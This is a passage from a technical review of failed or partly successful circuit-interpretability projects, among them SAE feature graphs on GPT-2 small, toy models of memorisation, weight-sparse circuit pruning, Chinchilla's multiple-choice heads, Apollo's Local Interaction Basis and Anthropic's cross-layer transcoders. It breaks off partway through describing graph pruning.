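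## Failed circuit projects written up by independent researchers

Researchers who work alone or in small mentored groups also abandon circuit projects, usually with no paper planned and no employer expecting a report. In mid-2025 two of them described their failures on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish. David Udell's *(Not) Explaining GPT-2-Small Forward Passes with Edge-Level Autoencoder Circuits* reports a failed attempt to explain single predictions with SAE features. Boris the Brave's *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* covers three projects he dropped while on sabbatical. One was a toy model of memorised facts, similar to one that Google DeepMind's team had left out of its own report.

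### How sparse feature circuits score a feature

Udell's project began with a complaint that many interpretability researchers treated SAE features as the right units for describing a model, even though he thought the only natural behaviour anyone had explained concretely was indirect object identification, in work that predated the SAE work. He overlooked the greater-than circuit, which was also older. The SAE circuit diagram he took as representative contained suggestive features, but he learned little from the connections between them and couldn't turn the diagram into pseudocode. His group at SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, set out to explain some ordinary behaviour of GPT-2 small completely in terms of SAE features, or else to show how the attempt fails.

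The group reimplemented a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Marks's team trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They treated each feature as a node in a graph. They also included each SAE's reconstruction error as a node, because these errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

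A node's score estimates how activation patching would change the task score $m$. For a node with activation $a$, the change is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

As in attribution patching, Marks and colleagues use gradients to estimate it, as a slope multiplied by a distance:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

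With only one prompt, there is no second run to patch from, so they set $a_{\text{patch}}$ to zero, and the estimate becomes $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$.

Udell's group worked with single prompts and scored each feature $f$ as

$$n_f = f\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. This is the single-prompt formula from Marks and colleagues with the loss as the metric and the sign reversed. Both teams kept the nodes with the largest absolute scores, so the sign doesn't affect which features they selected. The estimate itself may matter more. Marks's team found that the one-slope version was accurate for most nodes but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream, so in their own experiments they took the slope at ten points between the two activations. Udell describes only the one-slope version, which could have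 hidden early features from his graphs.

An edge's score estimates how much an upstream feature affects the loss by way of one downstream feature. By the chain rule, and again ignoring the sign, this is

$$e_{ij} = f_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial f_i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_j}$$

This formula counts some effects twice. Suppose feature A influences B, B influences C, and A also influences C directly. The slope of C with respect to A covers both routes, so a graph that shows this slope on the edge from A to C, next to the edges A to B and B to C, includes the detour twice. Marks and colleagues subtract it:

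$$\text{direct effect of A on C} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial A} - \frac{\partial C}{\partial B}\frac{\partial B}{\partial A}$$

The correction is harder in GPT-2 than in Pythia. In Pythia, a layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so each indirect path from one layer's residual stream to the next passes through either the heads or the MLP. GPT-2's MLP reads the output of the heads in its own layer, which adds a third indirect path through both. Using the Pythia formula unchanged would subtract this third path twice, because it is part of both the slope through the heads and the slope through the MLP. Udell lists all three paths as effects to remove but doesn't give the formula he used, so a reader would have to check the group's public code to see how he handled the third path.

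### Five prompts

The group began with a sanity check on the prompt "Copyright (C", which GPT-2 small continues with a closing parenthesis 82% of the time. Udell had studied this prompt in 2024, in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, with a slower method that ablated SAE features one at a time and recorded which features in the next layer changed. He found chains of features that kept one meaning through many layers, including a chain for being inside parentheses and others for words that begin with C. He tested the parenthesis chain on a new sentence, "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with". The model gave a closing parenthesis a probability of 42.2%, and ablating the chain removed all of that probability. Ablating an arbitrary chain of the same size removed only 3 percentage points.

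The gradient method ranked one of the C-word chains highest, and Udell counted the check as passed. The test was lenient because both methods used the same residual-stream SAEs on the same prompt, and the top-ranked chain concerned words beginning with C, which is not what the model predicted.

For the main test, the group ran five prompts and took the highest-scoring feature at the output end of each graph. They judged each feature by the tokens it promoted in that run, which is causal evidence, rather than by the texts that tend to activate it.

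| Prompt | Model's first choice | Did the top feature single it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Yes |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | No, it promoted various surnames of Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | No, it promoted capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | Yes |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | No |

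The top feature matched the prediction on two prompts out of five. The group then looked upstream of the two successful features, at the strongest influence from each earlier part of the model. For the closing-parenthesis feature, they could not identify a meaning for two of these influences, and the third seemed to concern casual exclamations. The list for the "question" feature was much the same and included two of the same nodes, the exclamation feature and one of the unclear features.

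Udell based his case against the method on the last node. In a good circuit explanation, each step back from the output should add to the account, and if the last node is uninformative, the rest of the graph can't make up for it. In the third prompt, for instance, learning what activated the feature for capitalised transition words would explain why the model favoured such words, but not why it favoured "Again" in particular.

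He concluded that the problem was ordinary SAEs, each of which approximates the model at only one point. He thought these local approximations couldn't be joined into a full explanation. He expected circuits to need units that span layers, and pointed to Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders as an approach that had worked.

### What five prompts can support

The project's first aim was to find at least one ordinary behaviour that SAE circuits explain fully. The group tried five prompts and didn't find one, and readers can accept that result as stated. The wider conclusion, that such circuits cannot give full explanations, covers every prompt and every way of building the graph, but Udell himself attributes it to a single "datapoint". Even the narrower match rate is uncertain, because two matches in a random sample of five prompts would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 5%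 and 85%.

Udell's prompts were probably not a random sample either. He doesn't explain how he chose them, and they are mostly famous phrases: a slogan, a line from *Hamlet*, a song lyric and the name of a basketball player. GPT-2 has presumably memorised these, and Google DeepMind's team had argued in 2023 that models are least likely to use intermediate steps that people can understand when they recall memorised items. A behaviour that follows a rule, such as the verb agreement that Marks and colleagues used, would have been a fairer test of the method.

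The missing contrast prompt may have mattered too. Marks's team built their verb-agreement circuits from pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Comparing the two sentences cancels out any feature equally active in both. In a comparison with zero activation, a feature strongly active on nearly all text can score highly on any prompt. This would explain why the same two nodes appeared upstream of a closing parenthesis and of the word "question". The group could have tested this explanation by checking how often those nodes are active on unrelated text, but Udell reports no such check.

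The last-node argument is weaker than it looks, because the group examined only one final feature per prompt. A model's output combines the contributions of many features. A feature that promotes surnames of Michaels and another that promotes basketball players could together produce "Jordan", even though each would fail the test alone. Udell also reports no faithfulness score for his graphs, so a reader can't tell how much of each prediction passed through the features he examined.

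The original paper also had readability problems, though its tone is far more positive. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. For the one circuit they describe in detail, agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold to keep the number of nodes they had to label manageable. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. They also asked machine-learning researchers from a training programme's chat channel to rate how interpretable individual features were. Features from this circuit scored 62.3 out of 100 on average, and randomly chosen neurons scored 32.6. Nobody rated the connections, which Udell found uninformative.

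Udell's diagnosis remains a guess, since the group didn't run cross-layer transcoders on the same prompts. Goodfire later trained them on GPT-2 small for the greater-than task. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports relevant, interpretable features, including some for odd and even numbers, as well as differences from the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had worked out by hand. This suggests that cross-layer transcoders give more readable parts on that model, but unlike Udell's prompts, Goodfire's task had a known rule behind it.

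### Looking for multiplication by logarithms

Boris the Brave's multiplication project started from a published success. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent a number as a helix. Activations along one direction grow steadily with the number, and several planes each represent it as an angle on a circle. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share the same angle, so the angle gives the last digit. To compute $a+b$, the models combine the angles for $a$ and $b$, much like moving a clock hand forward.

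Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

$$\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$$

A model that stored the logarithm of each number on a similar helix could therefore multiply with the mechanism it already uses to add. Boris the Brave adapted the addition code to look for this. One step needed rethinking because the original code used a discrete Fourier transform, which suits evenly spaced whole numbers, and the logarithms are generally not whole or evenly spaced.

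He found a direction that tracked the logarithm of the number and accounted for a fairly large share of the variation between number tokens. He found no significant effect from ablating it, and no sign that the model stores logarithms as angles. The direction is also weaker evidence than it seems. Over the numbers from 1 to 360, the range that the addition paper used, a number and its logarithm have a correlation of about 0.88, so any direction that grows with the number will partly track its logarithm. A researcher would need to show that the logarithm fits better than the number itself, and that the model uses it.

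Boris the Brave thought that models probably multiply in some other way. He pointed out that networks built from ReLU neurons can't easily compute logarithms or reverse them, except where tokens enter and leave the model. Products are also much larger than sums, so they often don't fit into one token, and the addition method depends on single-token answers. The angles for ordinary numbers have other uses, such as recording the last digit, so a model has good reason to learn them, but he saw no comparable use for angles of logarithms. He gave these reasons after the experiment, but they are specific enough to test. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the ordinary helix affects multiplication in their models, which fits his view that no logarithmic version is needed.

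### A table of random facts

Boris the Brave's *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a toy model that he built even though Neel Nanda had told him the problem was "cursed". The model takes two tokens, each with $m$ possible values, adds their vectors and passes the sum through one layer of ReLU neurons to output 0 or 1. The correct outputs come from an $m \times m$ table of random bits. One token stands for a person, the other for a question such as "what sport?", and each cell of the table is a fact. Training covers every cell, so the model has nothing to generalise.

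The simplest version gives each token a direction of its own, with no overlap. For tokens $a$ and $b$, neuron $i$ then computes

$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{ia} + W'_{ib} + c_i)$$

where $W$ and $W'$ are weights and $c_i$ is a constant. Boris the Brave gives an example in which two neurons store nine facts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

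The first matrix on the right shows the output of one neuron for every pair of tokens. The neuron's weights add 1 if the row is the first or third, add 1 if the column is the first or third, and subtract 1, so it outputs 1 only where both conditions hold. The other neuron covers two cells of the middle column in the same way. The network has split the table into simple blocks that add up to the right answers, much as standard matrix decompositions do.

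This example shows why such a circuit is hard to explain. The first neuron works only because rows 1 and 3 happen to contain 1s in the same two columns. If one of those four bits had been different, training would have had to find another split. A person could list the cells a neuron covers, but they have only that coincidence in common. Trained networks are messier than the example, since their weights aren't whole numbers, they subtract blocks as well as add them, and they spread the solution fairly evenly over all the neurons. DeepMind's team had reached a similar conclusion about memorisation by argument, and the toy model adds a mechanism that a reader can check by hand. The toy model applies only as far as real facts resemble random bits, which they do only partly.

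Boris the Brave also measured capacity. When the vectors and the neuron layer were about the same size, the loss reached zero at roughly $m^2/2$ parameters. The table holds $m^2$ bits, so each parameter stores about 2 bits. The best network he could design by hand stored 1.58 bits per parameter, so training had found a more efficient solution than any he could explain. He later learned that the 2-bit figure was already known. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) reports the same capacity for language models trained on facts such as the capital of the USA. *Memory 2*, a blog analysis of small networks, reports 2.4 bits per parameter for an MLP and 1 bit for a linear model, and leaves the origin of these figures as an open question. The MLPs designed by Hazy Research don't explain the gap between 1.58 and 2 either, because the theoretical minimum they match ignores constant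 factors.

The toy model's design also assumes part of the answer. Boris the Brave used a single layer because he believed that real models spread recall over several layers only to get more neurons, with little interaction between the layers. DeepMind's team had found that its five layers did depend on one another during the lookup at the athlete's name. His toy model represents the later step that combines a person with a question, so the two don't strictly conflict. But he reports no two-layer toy model, which would have tested the assumption.

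### Projects that died earlier

A reader commenting on *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* objected to the title because the projects came with notes and code, "which is further than most failed projects get". The reader thought the ones that "died" earlier would be more interesting, and had hoped for obvious blunders and bad decisions but found almost none. The reader wanted to see these because newcomers tend to repeat the same mistakes, some of which are invisible to the experienced people who could help.

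Both write-ups omit details of the work. Boris the Brave gives no effect sizes for the multiplication ablations and doesn't list the explanations he tried for the toy model before giving up. Udell doesn't report whether the group tried other prompts, or how long the project took. Boris the Brave's third project concerned ITDAs, a simplified relative of the SAE that is much easier to train. He reduced their reconstruction error by 10%, then stopped because he doubted the quality of the features and had other work to do. A reader discovered that his code was in a private repository, so nobody else could judge the features.

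Comments can supply some of what a post leaves out, but some posts get none. Udell's negative result had received 8 votes and no comments, while his more hopeful 2024 post on the same model had received 18 votes and 7 comments. One commenter on the 2024 post asked how he had tested his feature chains on random web text, and he replied with details missing from the post. The comparison covers only two posts, and many things affect how many people read them. Boris the Brave told a commenter that he hadn't expected anyone to read the projects in such depth.

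### A replication whose mistakes are on the page

In February 2026 Jacob Drori, a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication of work by Gao and colleagues. Their method trains transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, then prunes them to get small circuits for narrow tasks. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. The main findings mostly held up: the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked interpretable, unlike Udell's graphs. But Drori also found that the circuits misdescribed the model.

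He showed this in several ways. He pruned a model on a nonsense task, in which "when leo went to the woods," should be followed by "is" and the same sentence about Rita by "when". Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". In one circuit for the sensible task, an attention head attended evenly to all the words, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

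The clearest evidence came from a simplified version of indirect object identification, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing either the pronoun that matched the first person's gender or the one opposite to the second person's. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it must have been using the first name. Out of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low enough loss to count, but many of those found circuits that used only the second name, so a researcher who ran the pruning once could have published a wrong explanation.

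Drori traced part of the problem to layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before the output. In the full model, many nodes each push slightly towards the right answer. A pruned circuit keeps only a few of these nodes, but the rescaling amplifies their effect, so the circuit scores well without the rest. When he fixed the scale at the full model's values, pruning gave much larger circuits. To his surprise, this improved generalisation to same-gender sentences in one model and worsened it in another, though he said lucky or unlucky settings might explain the difference. A commenter suggested that many ablated nodes may also cancel each other out, and proposed testing each circuit against the worst choice of discarded nodes to ablate.

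Drori also lists his own poor decisions. He trained the sparse models together with extra components that linked them to an ordinary model, but none of his results used those components. His models also had different numbers of non-zero weights, which made them harder to compare cleanly. More importantly, he chose early on to replace discarded nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had replaced them with their averages. A commenter had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, even if that meant using about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

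## Papers that reported a partial failure

Research papers that report failures usually also report something that worked. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team located the parts of a very large language model that pick the letter in a multiple-choice question, but could only partly explain how those parts work. In 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a new method for splitting a network's activations into features. The method helped on small models but did little for language models.

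### Finding the heads that pick the letter

Most earlier searches for circuits had used small language models. The IOI circuit, for example, came from a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt gives an exam-style question from the MMLU benchmark and four options labelled A to D, then ends with "Answer: (", and the model has to produce the right letter.

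To answer a multiple-choice question, the model must know the answer and also find its label. Smaller versions of Chinchilla fail at finding the label. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when scored on the letter, where guessing gives 25%, and 32% when scored on the text of the options. The 70-billion version scored 68% on the letter and 65% on the text. The study covered only the labelling step, on six topics that Chinchilla handles particularly well.

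Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so there are 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs to search. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, which let the team compute each one's direct effect on the four letters without a separate run:

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U^{ABCD} f(p)$$

Here $f(p)$ is the component's output on prompt $p$, $W_U^{ABCD}$ is the part of the output matrix that scores the four letters, and $\mathrm{RMS}_p$ is the factor by which the model rescales its final activation. The team then subtracted the average over the four letters, so a component that raises all four equally scores zero. This leaves out components that only recognise that the answer should be a letter, several of which the team found while exploring.

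Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. To check this set, the team patched in all 45 outputs from a prompt with a different correct answer, and the model mostly switched to that answer.

Patching the components one at a time gave more confusing results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which include every indirect route through the model. On prompts where the right answer was B, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect. The team couldn't explain either finding. Later components can cancel a direct effect, so the team would normally have used total effects to remove false positives from the list, but they decided against it because the measurements were so erratic.

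"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" groups by attention pattern the heads that help Chinchilla answer multiple-choice questions, though the groups overlap. "Correct letter" heads attend from the last token to the label of the right option and raise that letter's score. Other heads attend about equally to all four labels, or mostly to one fixed letter regardless of the answer. A head that always attends to the same letter can't follow a general rule on its own, so part of Chinchilla's good performance may come from many narrow components acting together.

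The team also found that some heads, most notably head 18 in layer 24, attend to the text of the right option and pass information to the correct letter heads. A diffuse set of MLPs, which differs between correct letter heads, supplies the identity of the letter at each label.

### How the "Nth item" explanation weakened

An attention head attends most to the earlier position whose key vector best matches the query vector at the position it is reading from. To learn how the "correct letter" heads identify the right label, the team collected queries from the last token and keys from the four labels across 1,024 prompts. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, and found that only the product of the remainders carried information about which label was right.

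They then found that, in every head, three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation in these remainders. Patching in attention computed from these three directions alone had the same effect as using the full queries and keys.

Four points with their average subtracted always fit in three dimensions, so any head that tells four labels apart could produce this compression, whether it tracks their positions, their letters or something else. The team had located the information but still had to work out what it represented.

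They guessed that the directions encode "Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between options with periods or semicolons made no significant difference, nor did removing the opening sentence. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly even before any intervention, so that test gives little evidence about the heads.

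The queries and keys for random letters pointed in roughly the same directions as those for A to D, but they were shorter. So the heads seem to use a general signal for position in a list, together with something tied to the usual letters. The team suggested that Chinchilla's training data may have contained far more lists labelled A to D than lists labelled with arbitrary letters, so the model learned a stronger signal for A to D.

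Lieberum and colleagues also wrote the heads' operation as a short program, which computes each option's item number, finds the one that matches the right answer and copies its letter. They warned that the variable names were only approximately accurate. A variable for the item number implies that the choice of labels doesn't matter, but their tests had shown that it does. They concluded that such programs may suit a coarse description of a circuit, while detailed work probably has to use the linear algebra.

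### Later work on multiple choice

Lieberum and colleagues left most of the circuit unexplored, including how the model works out which option is right. Outside researchers can't access Chinchilla, so others have continued the work on open models. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied models from three families with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest, a Qwen model, could answer multiple-choice questions. This fits Lieberum and colleagues' suspicion in 2023 that the smaller Chinchilla models failed because such questions were rare in their training data.

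In Olmo 7B Instruct, Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the choice of letter mainly to layer 24, and within it to a single attention head. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the model's middle layers first favoured A, B, C and D, then the model switched abruptly to the letters in the prompt at layer 29. The Qwen model did the same at layer 23. If Chinchilla also works through the usual letters first, this might explain why the list signal was weaker for random letters, but neither team tested that.

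Both teams concentrated on the last token of the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also examined earlier tokens. They trained linear probes on school science questions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and could identify the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option. They then shuffled the labels while keeping the options in order. At the end of the options, the probe could still identify the winner's position but not its letter, while near the answer it could identify the letter but not the position. The models seem to choose an option by its place in the list and attach the letter afterwards.

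This is the best support so far for the "Nth item" idea, but the causal evidence is weaker than the probe results. When Wong and colleagues patched the probe's directions at the end of the options, the answer hardly changed. It changed sharply only when they patched the final opening bracket. The probe can therefore decode the early choice, but they haven't shown that the answer depends on it. They also studied only the residual stream and didn't determine whether particular attention heads carry out the two steps.

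Position alone may not explain how models look up items from earlier in a prompt when the lists are longer either. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that previous studies found a position-based method in contexts with seven groups of items, but that it predicted the models' behaviour poorly. The paper proposes two further mechanisms that work alongside it. A multiple-choice question with four options is short, so a purely positional account could look better there than it would elsewhere.

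In a related task, researchers also had trouble finding the heads that make the choice. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes three searches for the heads that a vision-language model uses to choose the next lettered panel. The heads that read out the chosen letter were easy to confirm, since replacing their outputs changed the letter every time. For the choice itself, the best set had 64 heads and changed the outcome in 44% of validation cases, short of the 80% the researchers required. Zeroing up to 64 of the top-ranked heads left the next letter unchanged in 87–99% of cases. The researchers concluded that the choice is distributed across many heads.

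Researchers now have a better idea of when a model chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and when it attaches a letter, but these studies don't trace the full path from the question to the choice, in Chinchilla or in an open model.

### Whether small-model circuits carry over

The Chinchilla study tested whether the methods work on a large model. The evidence is more encouraging on the related question of whether a circuit found in a small model also describes a larger one. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied four simple tasks, including IOI and greater-than, throughout the training of the Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they extracted the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

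The functions of individual attention heads changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the right name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and performance held steady.

To test whether the method had changed as well, the team identified the IOI circuit at the end of training and measured how much of the relevant effect each of its steps explained at earlier stages, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer, and they did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed. A score just above 50% leaves room for other components to contribute substantially, but these steps seem unlikely to matter so consistently if the models had switched to a different algorithm.

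The circuits did grow, however. Across the four tasks, the correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. A larger model may therefore follow the same algorithm and still be harder to explain, because more heads share each step. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose which script to write in, reports a similar problem in a footnote. Tests of the ten most important heads sometimes gave weaker results in larger models, which the paper says is probably because more than ten heads control the choice.

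These findings are compatible with the Chinchilla result. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, and the largest model in which they extracted circuits has a twenty-fifth of Chinchilla's parameters. They left out the two largest Pythia models because of the compute required. In the Chinchilla family, by contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model couldn't match answers to letters at all, so there was no smaller version of the circuit to study first. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, and that all their models came from one family.

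### Apollo's change of basis

Lieberum and colleagues used heads and whole MLPs as their units, and said that groups of neurons might be better. Apollo Research was trying to find better units. If a network represents features in superposition, separating them takes something like an SAE. But if there are no more features than dimensions, and the features simply lie along directions that don't match single neurons, rotating the activations would be enough to reveal them. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested this simpler possibility.

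The standard way to choose such directions is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A direction can vary a great deal without affecting anything the network does later, so Apollo's method, LIB, also considers each direction's influence on the next layer. It starts at the final layer and works backwards. At each layer, it runs PCA, drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then measures how strongly feature $i$ in the next layer responds to a small change along direction $j$ in this one. If $J_{ij}(x)$ is this response on input $x$, the method computes

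$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_i J_{ij}(x)\, J_{ij'}(x)$$

over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The eigenvectors of $M$ become the new directions, and their eigenvalues show how much influence each has on the next layer. LIB drops the directions with almost none and scales up the influential ones.

The team hoped that each feature in the new basis would connect to only a few features in the next layer. A graph with few connections is easier to read and might split into separate modules, each with its own job. The method provably gives the sparsest connections for a single input, but the team acknowledged in a footnote that extending this to a whole dataset was a guess.

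To compare LIB with PCA, they removed as many of the weakest connections as possible without losing accuracy and counted those that were left.

| | Fewer connections than PCA? | Clearer features than PCA? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, five models | Across attention in all five, across the MLP in three | No consistent difference |
| Image classifier, five models | In every layer of all five | One feature much clearer |
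| GPT-2 small | Slightly, in some layers | No |

The modular addition models were small transformers trained on clock arithmetic with 113 numbers. LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that the network doesn't use. In the layer between attention and the MLP, the team counted 14 apparently irrelevant features with PCA and 3 with LIB across the five models. But LIB's features were no easier to interpret. Researchers know that these networks use Fourier frequencies, so the team counted how many of the top ten features in each layer reflected a single frequency. In four of the models, the totals were 61 for LIB and 63 for PCA. LIB's overall total was higher only because of the fifth model, where LIB had 13 and PCA had 5. The team says it cherry-picked the modular addition graph in the main text as the simplest of the five.

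The gains on the image classifier were more convincing. The five networks sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Keeping only 25 connections between each pair of layers changed their accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. In each layer, LIB found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. The last of these directions separated the two groups almost as well as the network's own output (ROC AUC of 0.932, against 0.946). Setting this direction to its correct value for each photograph raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which shows that the network uses it. However, the classifiers were weak, only a little more accurate than a linear model trained on the raw pixels, which gets 41%.

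On GPT-2 small, the first four LIB features tracked a token's position in the text. The team found most of the others hard to interpret, and PCA gave very similar results. With either method, they could remove 80–95% of the connections before the model's loss rose by 0.1, which they considered a large increase. LIB did slightly better than PCA, but the difference was noisy, and the remaining connections were too dense to interpret.

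LIB did consistently beat PCA on sparsity in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model for which the team could use far more data. They computed the second step of the method from 50,000 text sequences there, compared with 500 for GPT-2 small. More data might therefore have helped on GPT-2 small too, but the team didn't try it. They explained that even if they could remove 90% of the connections instead of 80%, the graph would still be too dense for the detailed analysis they wanted.

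Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that their starting assumption was wrong for language models, which would mean that these models have more features than dimensions. The result fits this explanation, but the unproven step about whole datasets could also be at fault, or the connections might be dense whichever directions one chooses. The team planned to keep the underlying theory and extend the method to features in superposition.

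### What the abstracts admit

Lieberum and colleagues begin their abstract with the success, stating that existing techniques "naturally scale to Chinchilla". They then report "mixed results" on what the heads compute and call their account "only a partial explanation" when the labels are random. This is accurate but doesn't indicate the size of the gap. The figure of a third to a half appears only in the body, and the details of the puzzling result for answer B are in an appendix. They also don't mention in the abstract that most of the circuit before the output heads was still unknown. In their conclusion, they more bluntly call the results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

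Apollo's abstract states its failure more directly. It reports no substantial improvement in interpretability or sparsity on language models, and concludes that LIB "in its current form is not applicable to large language models". But it overstates LIB's success on modular addition, reporting sparser interactions without mentioning that PCA did better across the MLP in two of the five models. The paper's conclusion also calls LIB's features more interpretable on the small models, although the results section describes them as about as interpretable as PCA's.

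## A method paper that stated how often it failed

Lieberum's team and Apollo reported what failed in the cases they studied but did not estimate how often their methods would fail elsewhere. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published such an estimate along with a new way of tracing circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests much of it on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The method relies on cross-layer transcoders, which Udell had expected to succeed where his SAE graphs failed.

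### Replacing the MLPs

A cross-layer transcoder has one set of features for each layer of the model. The features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$ through an encoder matrix:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Each active feature can then write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one, so the prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all the features so far:

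$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training balances accuracy against feature activity, as it does for an SAE. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the graphs. Transformers often amplify the same signal over many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents this as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features with per-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1.

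The researchers then replaced every MLP with the transcoder and left the attention heads unchanged. For the research model, this replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a sample of ordinary text. To leave out easy tokens, the sample included only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The mismatches arise partly because small errors in earlier layers carry into later ones.

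### Building a graph for one prompt

A replacement whose output differs from the model's half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the real model, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. The corrected replacement exactly reproduces the real model's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

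The added differences appear in the attribution graph as error nodes, alongside nodes for the active features, the input tokens and the candidate next tokens. Each error node represents the part of an MLP's output at one layer and token that the features missed. It can influence later nodes, but it has no inputs because the researchers can't explain what produced it.

Once the transcoder replaces the MLPs and the attention patterns are fixed, features affect one another linearly. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

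$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ sums the weights along every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Udell's edges were slopes through the real MLPs, accurate only for small changes, whereas these are exact within the corrected replacement.

Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these first-letter features promote a feature for "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show.

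### Pruning and grouping by hand

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the influence along paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

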